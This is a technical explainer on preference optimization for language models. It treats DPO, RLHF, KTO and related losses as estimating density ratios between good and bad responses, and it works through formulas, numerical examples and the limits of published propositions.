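# Preference optimization as density ratio estimation between good and bad outputs

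## Preference data, policies and density ratios

Preference optimization tunes a language model on responses that people, or models standing in for them, have judged good or bad. It is part of post-training, the phase in which a developer adapts a model for use after training it to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three kinds of optimization: fine-tuning on examples of instructions carried out well, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

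Many of the training objectives proposed for this stage look different but estimate the same kind of quantity, a density ratio, which measures how many times more likely a response is among the good ones than among the bad ones. Statisticians have studied such ratios for decades and know a fair amount about when estimates of them fail.

### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

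A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $L$ tokens is the product of these, as Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) write in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*:

$$p_\theta(y|x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} p_\theta(y^k \mid x, y^{<k})$$

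The probability of the response given the prompt is the probability of its first token, times that of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, which here are entire responses.

These products get small very fast. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. But ratios of such numbers stay manageable. If a second model gives each of those tokens a probability 1.01 times as high, its probability for the whole response is about 7.3 times as high. Because the products are so small, programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and the ratio into a difference.

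The "densities" here are strictly probabilities, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many responses, as Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) note in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*. The term "density" comes from the statistical literature, which mostly treats continuous data.

Training also needs a fixed reference policy, $p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, for comparison. This is typically a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training, so the ratio $p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}}$ initially equals 1 for every response. It moves away from 1 as training changes a response's probability.

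### Pairwise and pointwise labels

Pairwise data compare two responses to the same prompt. In the standard procedure, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the reference policy generates both responses and a human annotator picks the better one. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the dispreferred response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). Developers can train offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, or online, collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

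Pointwise data consist of single responses labeled good or bad. A user who presses thumbs-up in a chat application supplies one such label, and no second response is needed for comparison. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that such labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons.

Discarding the pairing in pairwise data turns $n$ comparisons into pointwise data with $n$ good responses and $n$ bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this and found that their pointwise method performed as well as or better than a leading pairwise method on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. This suggests that the pairing is not essential, but it does not isolate the effect of pairing because the two methods also use different loss functions.

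The conversion changes what "good" means. One of the datasets that Higuchi and Suzuki used has four responses to each prompt, all scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring response became "chosen" and a random one of the other three became "rejected". Even if all four responses were poor, one would still be chosen, and a decent response could be rejected because another scored higher. Half the responses in such a dataset count as good, because each prompt contributes one chosen and one rejected response.

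Whatever the source of the labels, $p^+(y|x)$ denotes the distribution of responses labelled good for prompt $x$, and $p^-(y|x)$ the distribution of those labelled bad. The labels reflect the judgments of particular annotators. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) states that the "true preference" in its theory is the distribution an annotator defines, not a preference that all people share.

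Suppose the reference policy generates the responses and annotators approve a fraction $t$ of them. The two distributions then fit together like this:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y|x) = t\,p^+(y|x) + (1-t)\,p^-(y|x)$$

Every response to a single prompt is either good or bad, so the two groups together make up all the responses. Higuchi and Suzuki also assume that $t$, the class prior, is the same for every prompt. This mixture assumption is restrictive, because a model may answer nearly all simple arithmetic questions well and hardly any hard ones.

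### The reward objective and its KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to use comparisons. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a number $r(x,y)$, so that preferred responses score higher. They then adjust the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

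averaged over prompts. Read aloud: the average reward of responses drawn from the policy, minus beta times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy. That divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference.

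Without the penalty, a policy can gain reward even as its text becomes ungrammatical. Rafailov and colleagues give two further reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on, which are the only ones it scores accurately, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best policy has an exact formula:

$$p^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

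The optimal policy $p^*(y|x)$ is the reference probability times $e$ raised to the reward over $\beta$, divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Moving the penalty inside the average and collecting terms turns the objective for one prompt into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The $Z$ term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $p_\theta = p^*$, so $p^*$ maximizes the objective.

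To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose there are only two responses, A with reference probability 0.8 and reward 0, and B with reference probability 0.2 and reward 1. The best policy gives B a probability of 0.40 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.65 when $\beta = 0.5$.

Dividing the formula by $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives $p^*/p_{\text{ref}} = \exp(r/\beta)/Z$, so the reward determines the density ratio between the optimal policy and the reference. Higuchi and Suzuki start from this observation and estimate a ratio directly, without a reward model.

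### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

To get from comparisons to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second is the logistic function, $\sigma$, of the first response's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

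The Bradley-Terry model is also restrictive. If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of rewards can reproduce their choices, because A would have to score above itself. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the model cannot fit some preferences, however much data is available.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two steps of RLHF into one. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the best policy for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(p^*(y|x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Put the policy being trained in the place of $p^*$, and the Bradley-Terry model yields a loss that a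 computer can evaluate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, where $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ is how many times more likely the policy makes the response than the reference does. The logistic function turns the preferred response's implicit reward minus the dispreferred response's into a predicted probability that the annotator chose as they did. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the comparisons in the data.

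Before the first update, every implicit reward is zero, the predicted probability is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the policy's probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$. The difference in implicit rewards is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.139, so the predicted probability rises to 0.535 and the loss drops to 0.626. The loss would drop by the same amount if the probability of $y_w$ stayed the same and that of $y_l$ fell to a quarter of its initial value.

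### What a density ratio is

For good and bad responses, the density ratio is

$$w(y|x) = \frac{p^+(y|x)}{p^-(y|x)}$$

or, in words, the probability of a response among the good ones divided by its probability among the bad ones. A value of 4 means that the response turns up four times as often in a thousand good responses as in a thousand bad ones. A value of 1 means that seeing the response reveals nothing about its label. The ratio does not depend on how many good and bad responses there are overall.

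Estimating $p^+$ and $p^-$ separately and dividing them tends to give a poor estimate of $w$. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, point out that the classical kernel density estimator, which places a small bump of probability on each observation and adds them up, loses accuracy in high dimensions. They appeal to Vapnik's principle, which is to avoid estimating densities when the task at hand is easier than that. Estimating the ratio is easier because, as Arenz and Neumann (2020) observe in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, two densities determine their ratio but cannot be recovered from it.

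Division also magnifies errors. If a response has probability 0.02 among good outputs and 0.002 among bad ones, then $w = 10$. Overestimating the denominator by 0.001 lowers the estimate to about 6.7, and underestimating it by the same amount raises the estimate to 20.

Language models, unlike kernel estimators, are excellent at assigning probabilities to text, so a developer could fine-tune one model on good responses and another on bad ones, then divide their probabilities. Estimating the ratio directly is easier, because nearly everything that makes a response probable, such as its grammar and topic, is common to both groups. If $p^+ = h a$ and $p^- = h b$, where $h$ is the common part, then $w = a/b$ and $h$ drops out. Separate models would each have to capture $h$, each with its own errors, and those errors would not cancel. Even so, Arenz and Neumann warn that ratios remain hard to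 approximate in high dimensions, especially where neither distribution supplies samples.

### From a classifier to the ratio

The simplest direct method is to train a classifier that tells good responses from bad and read the ratio off its output. Imagine a pool in which a share $t$ of the responses is good. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a response from the pool is good:

$$P(\text{good} \mid x,y) = \frac{t\,p^+(y|x)}{t\,p^+(y|x) + (1-t)\,p^-(y|x)}$$

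The probability of "bad" has the same denominator, with $(1-t)\,p^-$ on top. Divide one by the other, and the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x,y)} = \frac{t}{1-t}\; w(y|x)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log w(y|x) + \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If a classifier outputs exactly the right probabilities, its log-odds equal the log density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the class prior, so subtracting that constant gives the log density ratio.

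Take a response with probability 0.04 among the good and 0.01 among the bad, so $w = 4$, and a pool of 1,000 responses.

With $t = 0.5$, the pool holds 500 good responses and 500 bad ones. The response appears about 20 times among the good and 5 times among the bad. A perfect classifier gives it a probability of $20/25 = 0.8$ of being good, which is odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.386. The prior term is $\log 1 = 0$, so the log-odds equal $\log w$.

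With $t = 0.2$ there are 200 good and 800 bad responses. The same response now appears about 8 times in each group, and the perfect classifier gives it a probability of 0.5, or log-odds of 0. The prior term is $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.386$. Subtracting it from 0 gives 1.386, which is $\log 4$ again. Without the correction, one would conclude that $w = 1$ and that the response carries no information about quality.

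In practice, the prior term is estimated from the counts of the two classes in the training data, as Sugiyama and colleagues do. So $t$ is the share of good responses in the classifier's training data, and if a developer has balanced that data by hand, $t$ may be far from the share of good responses among the model's ordinary outputs. The constant cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, much as $Z(x)$ does in DPO, but it does not cancel in pointwise methods.

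Errors in the classifier's probabilities carry over to the density ratio estimated from them. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, showed that essentially any loss suited to estimating class probabilities, including the logistic loss, can also be used to estimate the ratio. Nock, Menon and Ong (2016), in *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications*, extended the result to more than two classes. They measure error with Bregman divergences, which are error measures built from convex functions. A small error in the class probabilities under one such divergence means a small error in the ratio under a matching one. The classifier therefore needs accurate probabilities, which takes more than putting most responses on the right side of 0.5.

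### Where ratio estimation came from

Likelihood ratios are much older than language models. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald and Alan Turing independently devised tests that add up the log-likelihood ratio of two hypotheses as observations arrive and stop once the total crosses a threshold. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020) recount this history in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*. Wald and Turing could write down both distributions. Estimating a ratio from samples alone became a separate subject later.

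Density ratios can correct for covariate shift, in which a model's inputs in use are distributed differently from those in its training data. A hospital might train a diagnostic model mostly on young patients and apply it mostly to old ones. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that the mismatch can be corrected by weighting each training example by a density ratio, the density of its input in use divided by its density in training. Density ratios also help with two-sample comparison, which tests whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. If they do, the ratio of their densities is 1 everywhere, so an estimated ratio that differs clearly from 1 is evidence that they do not.

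Noise-contrastive estimation is the method most closely related to preference optimization. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced it in *Noise-contrastive estimation* to fit models whose probabilities do not add up to one because the normalizing sum takes too much computation. The method trains a logistic regression to distinguish real data from artificial noise, using the model's log-density in the regression. Because the noise density is known, an estimate of the ratio of data density to noise density also gives the data density. A reference policy can serve as the noise distribution because its probability for any response is computable, so an estimate of $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$ also gives an estimate of $p^+$.

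Preference optimization inherits difficulties from density ratio estimation, and three of them matter most for language models. The first is variance. Where $w$ is large, bad responses are rare by definition, so the estimate depends on a handful of samples. The second is a mismatch in support, the set of responses to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. A response that occurs among the good and never among the bad has an infinite ratio, and Takahashi and colleagues consider such mismatches likely in preference data. The third is the class prior $t$, which was assumed to be known in the two worked cases above. For a language model, somebody has to choose or estimate $t$, and the same value has to be used for every prompt.

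## Which ratio each training objective estimates

Papers on preference optimization use the words "density ratio" for three different quantities:

- Pairwise odds, $P(a \succ b \mid x)/P(b \succ a \mid x)$, compare two responses $a$ and $b$ to one prompt. Odds of 9 mean that annotators choose $a$ nine times for every time they choose $b$.
- Good over bad, $w(y|x) = p^+(y|x)/p^-(y|x)$, concerns a single response.
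- Good over reference, $p^+(y|x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, also concerns a single response. Multiplying it by $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives $p^+$.

Kim and colleagues work with pairwise odds. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes DPO in terms of the density ratio of good to bad outputs, and Higuchi and Suzuki estimate the inverse of that ratio. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) targets the ratio of good to reference outputs, as do Takahashi and colleagues. A policy can fit one of these ratios perfectly and still fit another poorly.

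Pairwise odds can also be a different kind of density ratio. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) suppose that an annotator has an "implicit preference distribution" over responses, $q^*$, and chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $q^*(a)/(q^*(a)+q^*(b))$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log q^*$ as the reward. The odds are then $q^*(a)/q^*(b)$, which compares the density of one distribution at two responses, whereas $w$ compares the densities of two distributions at the same response. To test the idea, they drew 32,768 pairs of numbers between −10 and 10, simulated an annotator whose preference distribution had two humps, and trained a small network to predict the annotator's choices. The network recovered both humps.

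The same approach also works for individual tokens. *TokenRatio* (2026) assumes a Bradley-Terry model for the choice of each next token and fits it using only comparisons of complete responses.

### What DPO learns from independent winners and losers

Suppose that each training pair consists of a winner drawn from $p^+$ and a loser drawn independently from $p^-$, as happens when a developer takes thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses to one prompt and pairs them at random. The pair appears with $a$ as the winner with probability $p^+(a)\,p^-(b)$, and with $b$ as the winner with probability $p^+(b)\,p^-(a)$. (The prompt $x$ is the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out.) The odds that $a$ is the winner are therefore

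$$\frac{p^+(a)\,p^-(b)}{p^+(b)\,p^-(a)} = \frac{w(a)}{w(b)}$$

DPO is a logistic regression on the margin, which is the implicit reward of one response minus that of the other. The logistic loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds equal the true ones, so the best margin is

$$\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \log w(a) - \log w(b)$$

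This holds for every pair of responses, which means that $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ and $\log w$ differ only by a constant for the prompt. Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the optimal policy:

$$p_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; w(y|x)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO multiplies each reference probability by the good-over-bad ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$, then rescales the results to add up to one.

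Pan and colleagues prove this result by showing that the derivative of the loss is zero at this policy. Independent sampling gives the odds the form $w(a)/w(b)$, which is a Bradley-Terry model with $\log w$ as the reward, so they do not need to assume Bradley-Terry as a theory of how people choose. They also show that the same policy solves the RLHF problem with $\log w$ in place of a learned reward, so the density ratio serves as the reward even if no reward model was fitted.

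DPO recovers the good distribution $p^+$ if $p_{\text{ref}} = p^-$ and $\beta = 1$, because the formula then gives $p^- \times p^+/p^- = p^+$. Developers seldom meet either condition.

Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$, so the exponent $1/\beta$ is between about 10 and 33. If a response is twice as common among the good outputs as among the bad ones, its reference probability is multiplied, before rescaling, by about a thousand when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by about ten billion when $\beta$ is 0.03.

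As for the reference policy, developers commonly do the reverse of what the formula asks. They first fine-tune the model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference, a habit that Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, point out. That brings $p_{\text{ref}}$ close to $p^+$, and DPO's target becomes roughly $p^+ w^{1/\beta}$, which overshoots the good distribution. Won and colleagues ask which losers would make DPO reach a chosen target $p^*$ if the winners come from the reference policy. Their answer is

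$$p^-(y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{p^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

so losers should be most over-represented where the target is to lose the most probability. Putting this $p^-$ into the DPO formula does return $p^*$. If the target is the reference policy itself, the losers must have the same distribution as the winners, and the data then contain nothing to learn.

### From good over bad to good over reference

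Higuchi and Suzuki's mixture assumption, with the same $t$ for every prompt, connects the two single-response ratios:

$$p_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-$$

Divide $p^+$ by both sides of this equation, then divide the numerator and denominator on the right by $p^-$:

$$\frac{p^+}{p_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{p^+}{t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-} = \frac{w}{t\,w + 1 - t}$$

The good-over-reference ratio equals 1 when $w = 1$ and rises more and more slowly as $w$ increases. With $t = 0.5$, a response with $w = 6$ is 1.71 times as common among good responses as in the reference policy's output, and one with $w = 600$ is 1.997 times as common. The ratio levels off because the reference policy's output includes the good responses, which limits how much rarer a response can be in that output than among the good responses.

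DPO uses $w^{1/\beta}$ where this identity has $w/(tw + 1 - t)$. An example with three possible responses shows how much that matters. Let $t = 0.5$, and let the good and bad distributions be as follows:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good distribution, $p^+$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bad distribution, $p^-$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reference policy, $p_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
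| Good over bad, $w$ | 6 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Good over reference, $p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$ | 1.71 | 1 | 0.286 |
| DPO policy, $\beta = 2$ | 0.659 | 0.231 | 0.110 |
| DPO policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.854 | 0.122 | 0.024 |
| DPO policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | nearly 1 | 0.000000014 | less than $10^{-15}$ |

For $\beta = 1$, the products $p_{\text{ref}} w$ are 2.1, 0.3 and 0.058, which add up to 2.458. Dividing each product by that sum gives the policy in the table. Response A has a probability of 0.854, although it makes up only 60% of the good responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, response B appears about once in 70 million outputs, even though it was 30% of the good responses and no worse than neutral.

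Tuning $\beta$ does not solve this. To match the good distribution's 2:1 ratio of A to B, one needs $\beta = 3.3$, but to match its 3:1 ratio of B to C one needs $\beta = 1.4$. More generally, it follows from the two formulas that with any $\beta$ of 1 or below, DPO's target equals $p^+$ only if the good and bad distributions are identical. (This is for data that satisfy the mixture assumption. The earlier case, in which $p_{\text{ref}} = p^-$, corresponds to $t = 0$.)

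Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. DPO was designed to maximize a reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference. A developer who wants the single best answer to every question may be happy to see A nearly every time, but one who wants the range of good answers that annotators approved would not be. Higuchi and Suzuki wanted that range, and used the identity to build direct density ratio optimization, a loss with $p^+$ as its target.

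### When annotators compare two draws from one policy

The winners and losers have been independent so far, but in an actual comparison they are not, because the annotator sees two responses and one wins only if the other loses. Dumoulin and colleagues describe drawing both responses independently from the pretrained model as a common choice.

Suppose a policy gives two responses, A and B, with equal probability, and annotators prefer A to B with odds of 9:1. In 100 comparisons, about 25 pair A with itself, 25 pair B with itself, and 50 are mixed. Annotators choose A in 45 of the mixed pairs. The winners are then 70 A's and 30 B's, and the losers are the reverse. The winner-over-loser ratio is $7/3$ for A and $3/7$ for B, and dividing the first by the second gives about 5.4, which is below the true odds of 9.

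This understatement is not peculiar to the example. Under the Bradley-Terry model, let $u_a = e^{r(a)}$, so that $a$ beats $b$ with probability $u_a/(u_a+u_b)$. If both responses come from a policy $q$, a short calculation gives the winner-over-loser ratio of $a$:

$$w(a) = \frac{u_a}{\bar{u}(a)}, \qquad \bar{u}(a) = \frac{\sum_b q(b)\,\dfrac{u_b}{u_a+u_b}}{\sum_b q(b)\,\dfrac{1}{u_a+u_b}}$$

Here $\bar{u}(a)$ is a weighted average of the opponents' strengths, with weights proportional to $q(b)/(u_a+u_b)$. As $u_a$ grows, these weights shift toward strong opponents, so a stronger response has a larger divisor $\bar{u}(a)$. When $a$ is the stronger response, $w(a)/w(b)$ is therefore smaller than the true odds $u_a/u_b$.

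Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found a related effect in the winners alone. They aim to recover the density behind experts' choices between pairs of points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of that density's logarithm equals the slope of the winners' log-density times a factor that varies from point to point. Their formula implies that this factor exceeds 1 for the version of the model used here, if the points compared are spread evenly. The winners' distribution is then flatter than the density behind the choices, just as the winners above favor A by only 7:3. Because the factor varies, raising the winners' distribution to a fixed power will not generally undo the flattening.

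The 100 comparisons above can lead to three different policies. Let the reference policy be the one that produced the responses, and let $\beta = 1$:

- DPO trained on the pairs as annotators saw them gives A a probability of 0.9, in line with the 9:1 odds. (Identical pairs have a margin of zero and don't affect training.)
- DPO trained on the same winners and losers, shuffled into new pairs, gives A a probability of 0.845, because its target is now $p_{\text{ref}} w$.
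- Fine-tuning on the winners alone gives A a probability of 0.7.

So shuffling discards information. With only two possible responses, the opposite error could also occur. If the developer first deleted the identical pairs, A would make up 90% of the winners and 10% of the losers, and the quotient would be 81. Long responses are almost never identical, so this matters little for language models except when answers are very short.

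In comparisons of this kind, the winners and losers together follow the distribution of the policy that generated them. If that policy is the reference, the mixture assumption holds exactly, with $t = 0.5$ for every prompt, but "good" then means only that a response won its comparison.

### Proposition 1 of Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues start from the pairwise odds and leave $p^+$ and $p^-$ out of the account. Their Proposition 1 states that the policy $p^*$ that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

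$$\frac{p^*(a|x)}{p^*(b|x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b|x)} \times \left(\frac{P(a \succ b \mid x)}{P(b \succ a \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities for two responses equals the reference policy's ratio times the pairwise odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At the optimum, the predicted probability $\sigma(\text{margin})$ equals the actual preference probability, so the margin equals the log-odds. Writing out the margin, dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating then gives the result.

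This formula is attractive because it contains neither a reward model nor the sum $Z(x)$. Kim and colleagues treat preference optimization as matching a ratio computed from the policy to a ratio in the data. Logistic regression gives the DPO loss, and other ways of measuring the error give other losses with the same optimum.

The DPO formula includes the reference policy, but Dumoulin and colleagues leave it out and suggest using the annotator's implicit preference distribution as the policy. Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and annotators prefer A with odds of 9:1. Dumoulin and colleagues' policy gives A a probability of 0.9. The DPO policy with $\beta = 1$ gives it 0.69, because it multiplies the reference odds of 1:4 by 9. Won and colleagues tested which approach suits real data by training on instruction-following preferences with $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$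 as the score and, separately, with $\beta\log p_\theta$. They conclude that real preferences fit the first better. The evidence is indirect, because removing the reference from the score also removes what keeps the policy from drifting.

Proposition 1 requires preferences that fit a difference of scores. Suppose that annotators prefer A to B and B to C, each with odds of 2:1. The left-hand sides of the formula multiply, since $p^*(A)/p^*(B)$ times $p^*(B)/p^*(C)$ is $p^*(A)/p^*(C)$, so the odds of A over C must be 4:1. If annotators actually prefer A to C with odds of 3:1, no policy satisfies the formula for all three pairs. The formula can therefore fail even when preferences are not cyclic. Kim and colleagues justify the step by the optimality condition of logistic regression, but that condition guarantees correct probabilities only if each pair's margin can be set separately, which DPO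 does not allow because it has one score per response.

The DPO loss still has a minimum in such cases. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that for general preferences this minimum is unique but usually has no explicit formula, only a condition that depends on how often each response is sampled. Pan and colleagues' analysis of the training steps helps to explain this condition. A step raises the probability of a response if annotators prefer it to its sampled opponents more often than the current policy predicts, and lowers it if they prefer it less often. The policy stops changing when the predicted and actual win rates agree for every response.

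Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with odds of 2:1. If the three responses are equally common in the data, each wins half of its comparisons, and DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If C is very rare, A is mostly compared with B and wins about two thirds of its comparisons, so DPO raises A relative to B. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases and only the sampling differs, so the policy does not consistently reproduce any pairwise ratio in the data.

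Another premise is that matching the ratios uniquely determines the policy. Kim and colleagues identify the ratio $p^*(a)/p^*(b)$ with the "concrete score", a quantity from work on generative models that is known to determine a distribution uniquely. *Target Concrete Score Matching* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) states the condition under which this works. If a line joins every two items whose ratio is available, the lines must connect all the items with non-zero probability, directly or through other items. Dumoulin and colleagues' theorem has the stronger requirement that every pair of responses has some chance of being compared.

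Real preference data often have a single comparison per prompt. Suppose that a prompt has four possible responses and that the data determine only a 2:1 ratio of A to B and a 3:1 ratio of C to D. Then the policies (0.6, 0.3, 0.075, 0.025) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.7275, 0.2425) fit equally well, although the first answers with A or B 90% of the time and the second only 3%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a more extreme case. If the data contain one pair and the annotator's choice is treated as certain, a policy that gives the winner a probability of 0.1 and the loser a probability of 0 minimizes the DPO loss, no matter how it distributes the remaining 0.9 among other responses.

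In practice, a language model shares its weights across all prompts and responses, so training on one comparison also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared. How the model assigns that remaining probability therefore depends on how the network generalizes, not on Proposition 1.

Kim and colleagues' guarantee that all their losses have the same optimum applies "under sufficient model capacity", and they acknowledge that limited capacity and imperfect training often prevent models from reaching it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) derives the identity between rewards and policies for tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for each response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ responses of 200 tokens, but a language model has perhaps $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ weights, so responses share weights and their probabilities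 can't all be adjusted separately. When a model can't match all the ratios, it has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others. The choice of loss and the frequency of each pair in the data affect which pairs it fits better.

### Alignment as imitation of the chosen responses

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO are forms of imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the behavior of an expert. The expert here is the distribution of chosen responses, $p^+$. If they are right, both methods estimate the density ratio of $p^+$ to the reference distribution.

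Their argument begins with a policy of the form $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}/Z$, where $r$ is an adjustable reward. Fitting it to the chosen responses by maximum likelihood means minimizing the average of

$$-\,r(x,y_w) + \log \sum_{y} p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$$

Xiao and colleagues avoid the sum over all responses by replacing the reference policy with a distribution that gives probability one half each to the pair's winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. The expression then becomes, up to a constant, $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, which is the ordinary loss for training a reward model on comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage transfers the fitted distribution into the policy. They conclude that, for $\beta = 1$, the final policy equals the distribution of chosen responses.

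Replacing the exact sum with the two-response stand-in changes what the loss estimates. In the earlier example, two responses are equally likely and the odds are 9:1 in favor of A. With the exact sum, the fitted policy matches the distribution of winners and gives A a probability of 0.7. With the stand-in, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, whose optimum gives A a probability of 0.9. Collecting more comparisons would not close this gap. In this setting, preference training pushes the policy further toward winning responses than imitating the winners would.

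Xiao and colleagues also propose a new method, direct imitation learning, which does not use the Bradley-Terry model. Its default loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\,\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The first term raises the ratio $\rho = p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$ on winners, and the second lowers it on losers. If the losers are samples from the reference policy, each response contributes $-p^+\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{ref}}\,\rho^2$ to the average loss, where $p^+$ is the distribution of winners. This contribution is smallest at $\rho = p^+/p_{\text{ref}}$, which makes the policy equal to $p^+$.

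The ratio an objective estimates depends on where the rejected responses come from. Xiao and colleagues say that both responses in a pair typically come from the reference policy, and annotators then choose between them. The rejected responses alone therefore follow $p^-$, not $p_{\text{ref}}$. Xiao and colleagues still use them as stand-ins for reference samples, arguing that they want to make such responses less likely and that the substitution works well in experiments.

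With losers from $p^-$, each response's contribution is smallest at $\rho = w$. In the three-response example, this would require a policy with probabilities 2.1, 0.3 and 0.058, which add up to far more than 1. The best valid policy is about (0.975, 0.025, 0). It is further from the good distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) than the DPO policy with $\beta = 1$, and it never produces response C.

Xiao and colleagues mention in passing that the chosen and rejected responses could be pooled to approximate the reference policy. The mixture identity is a reason to prefer that option. When both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the pooled responses follow $p_{\text{ref}}$ exactly, and the loss then has its minimum at $p^+$.

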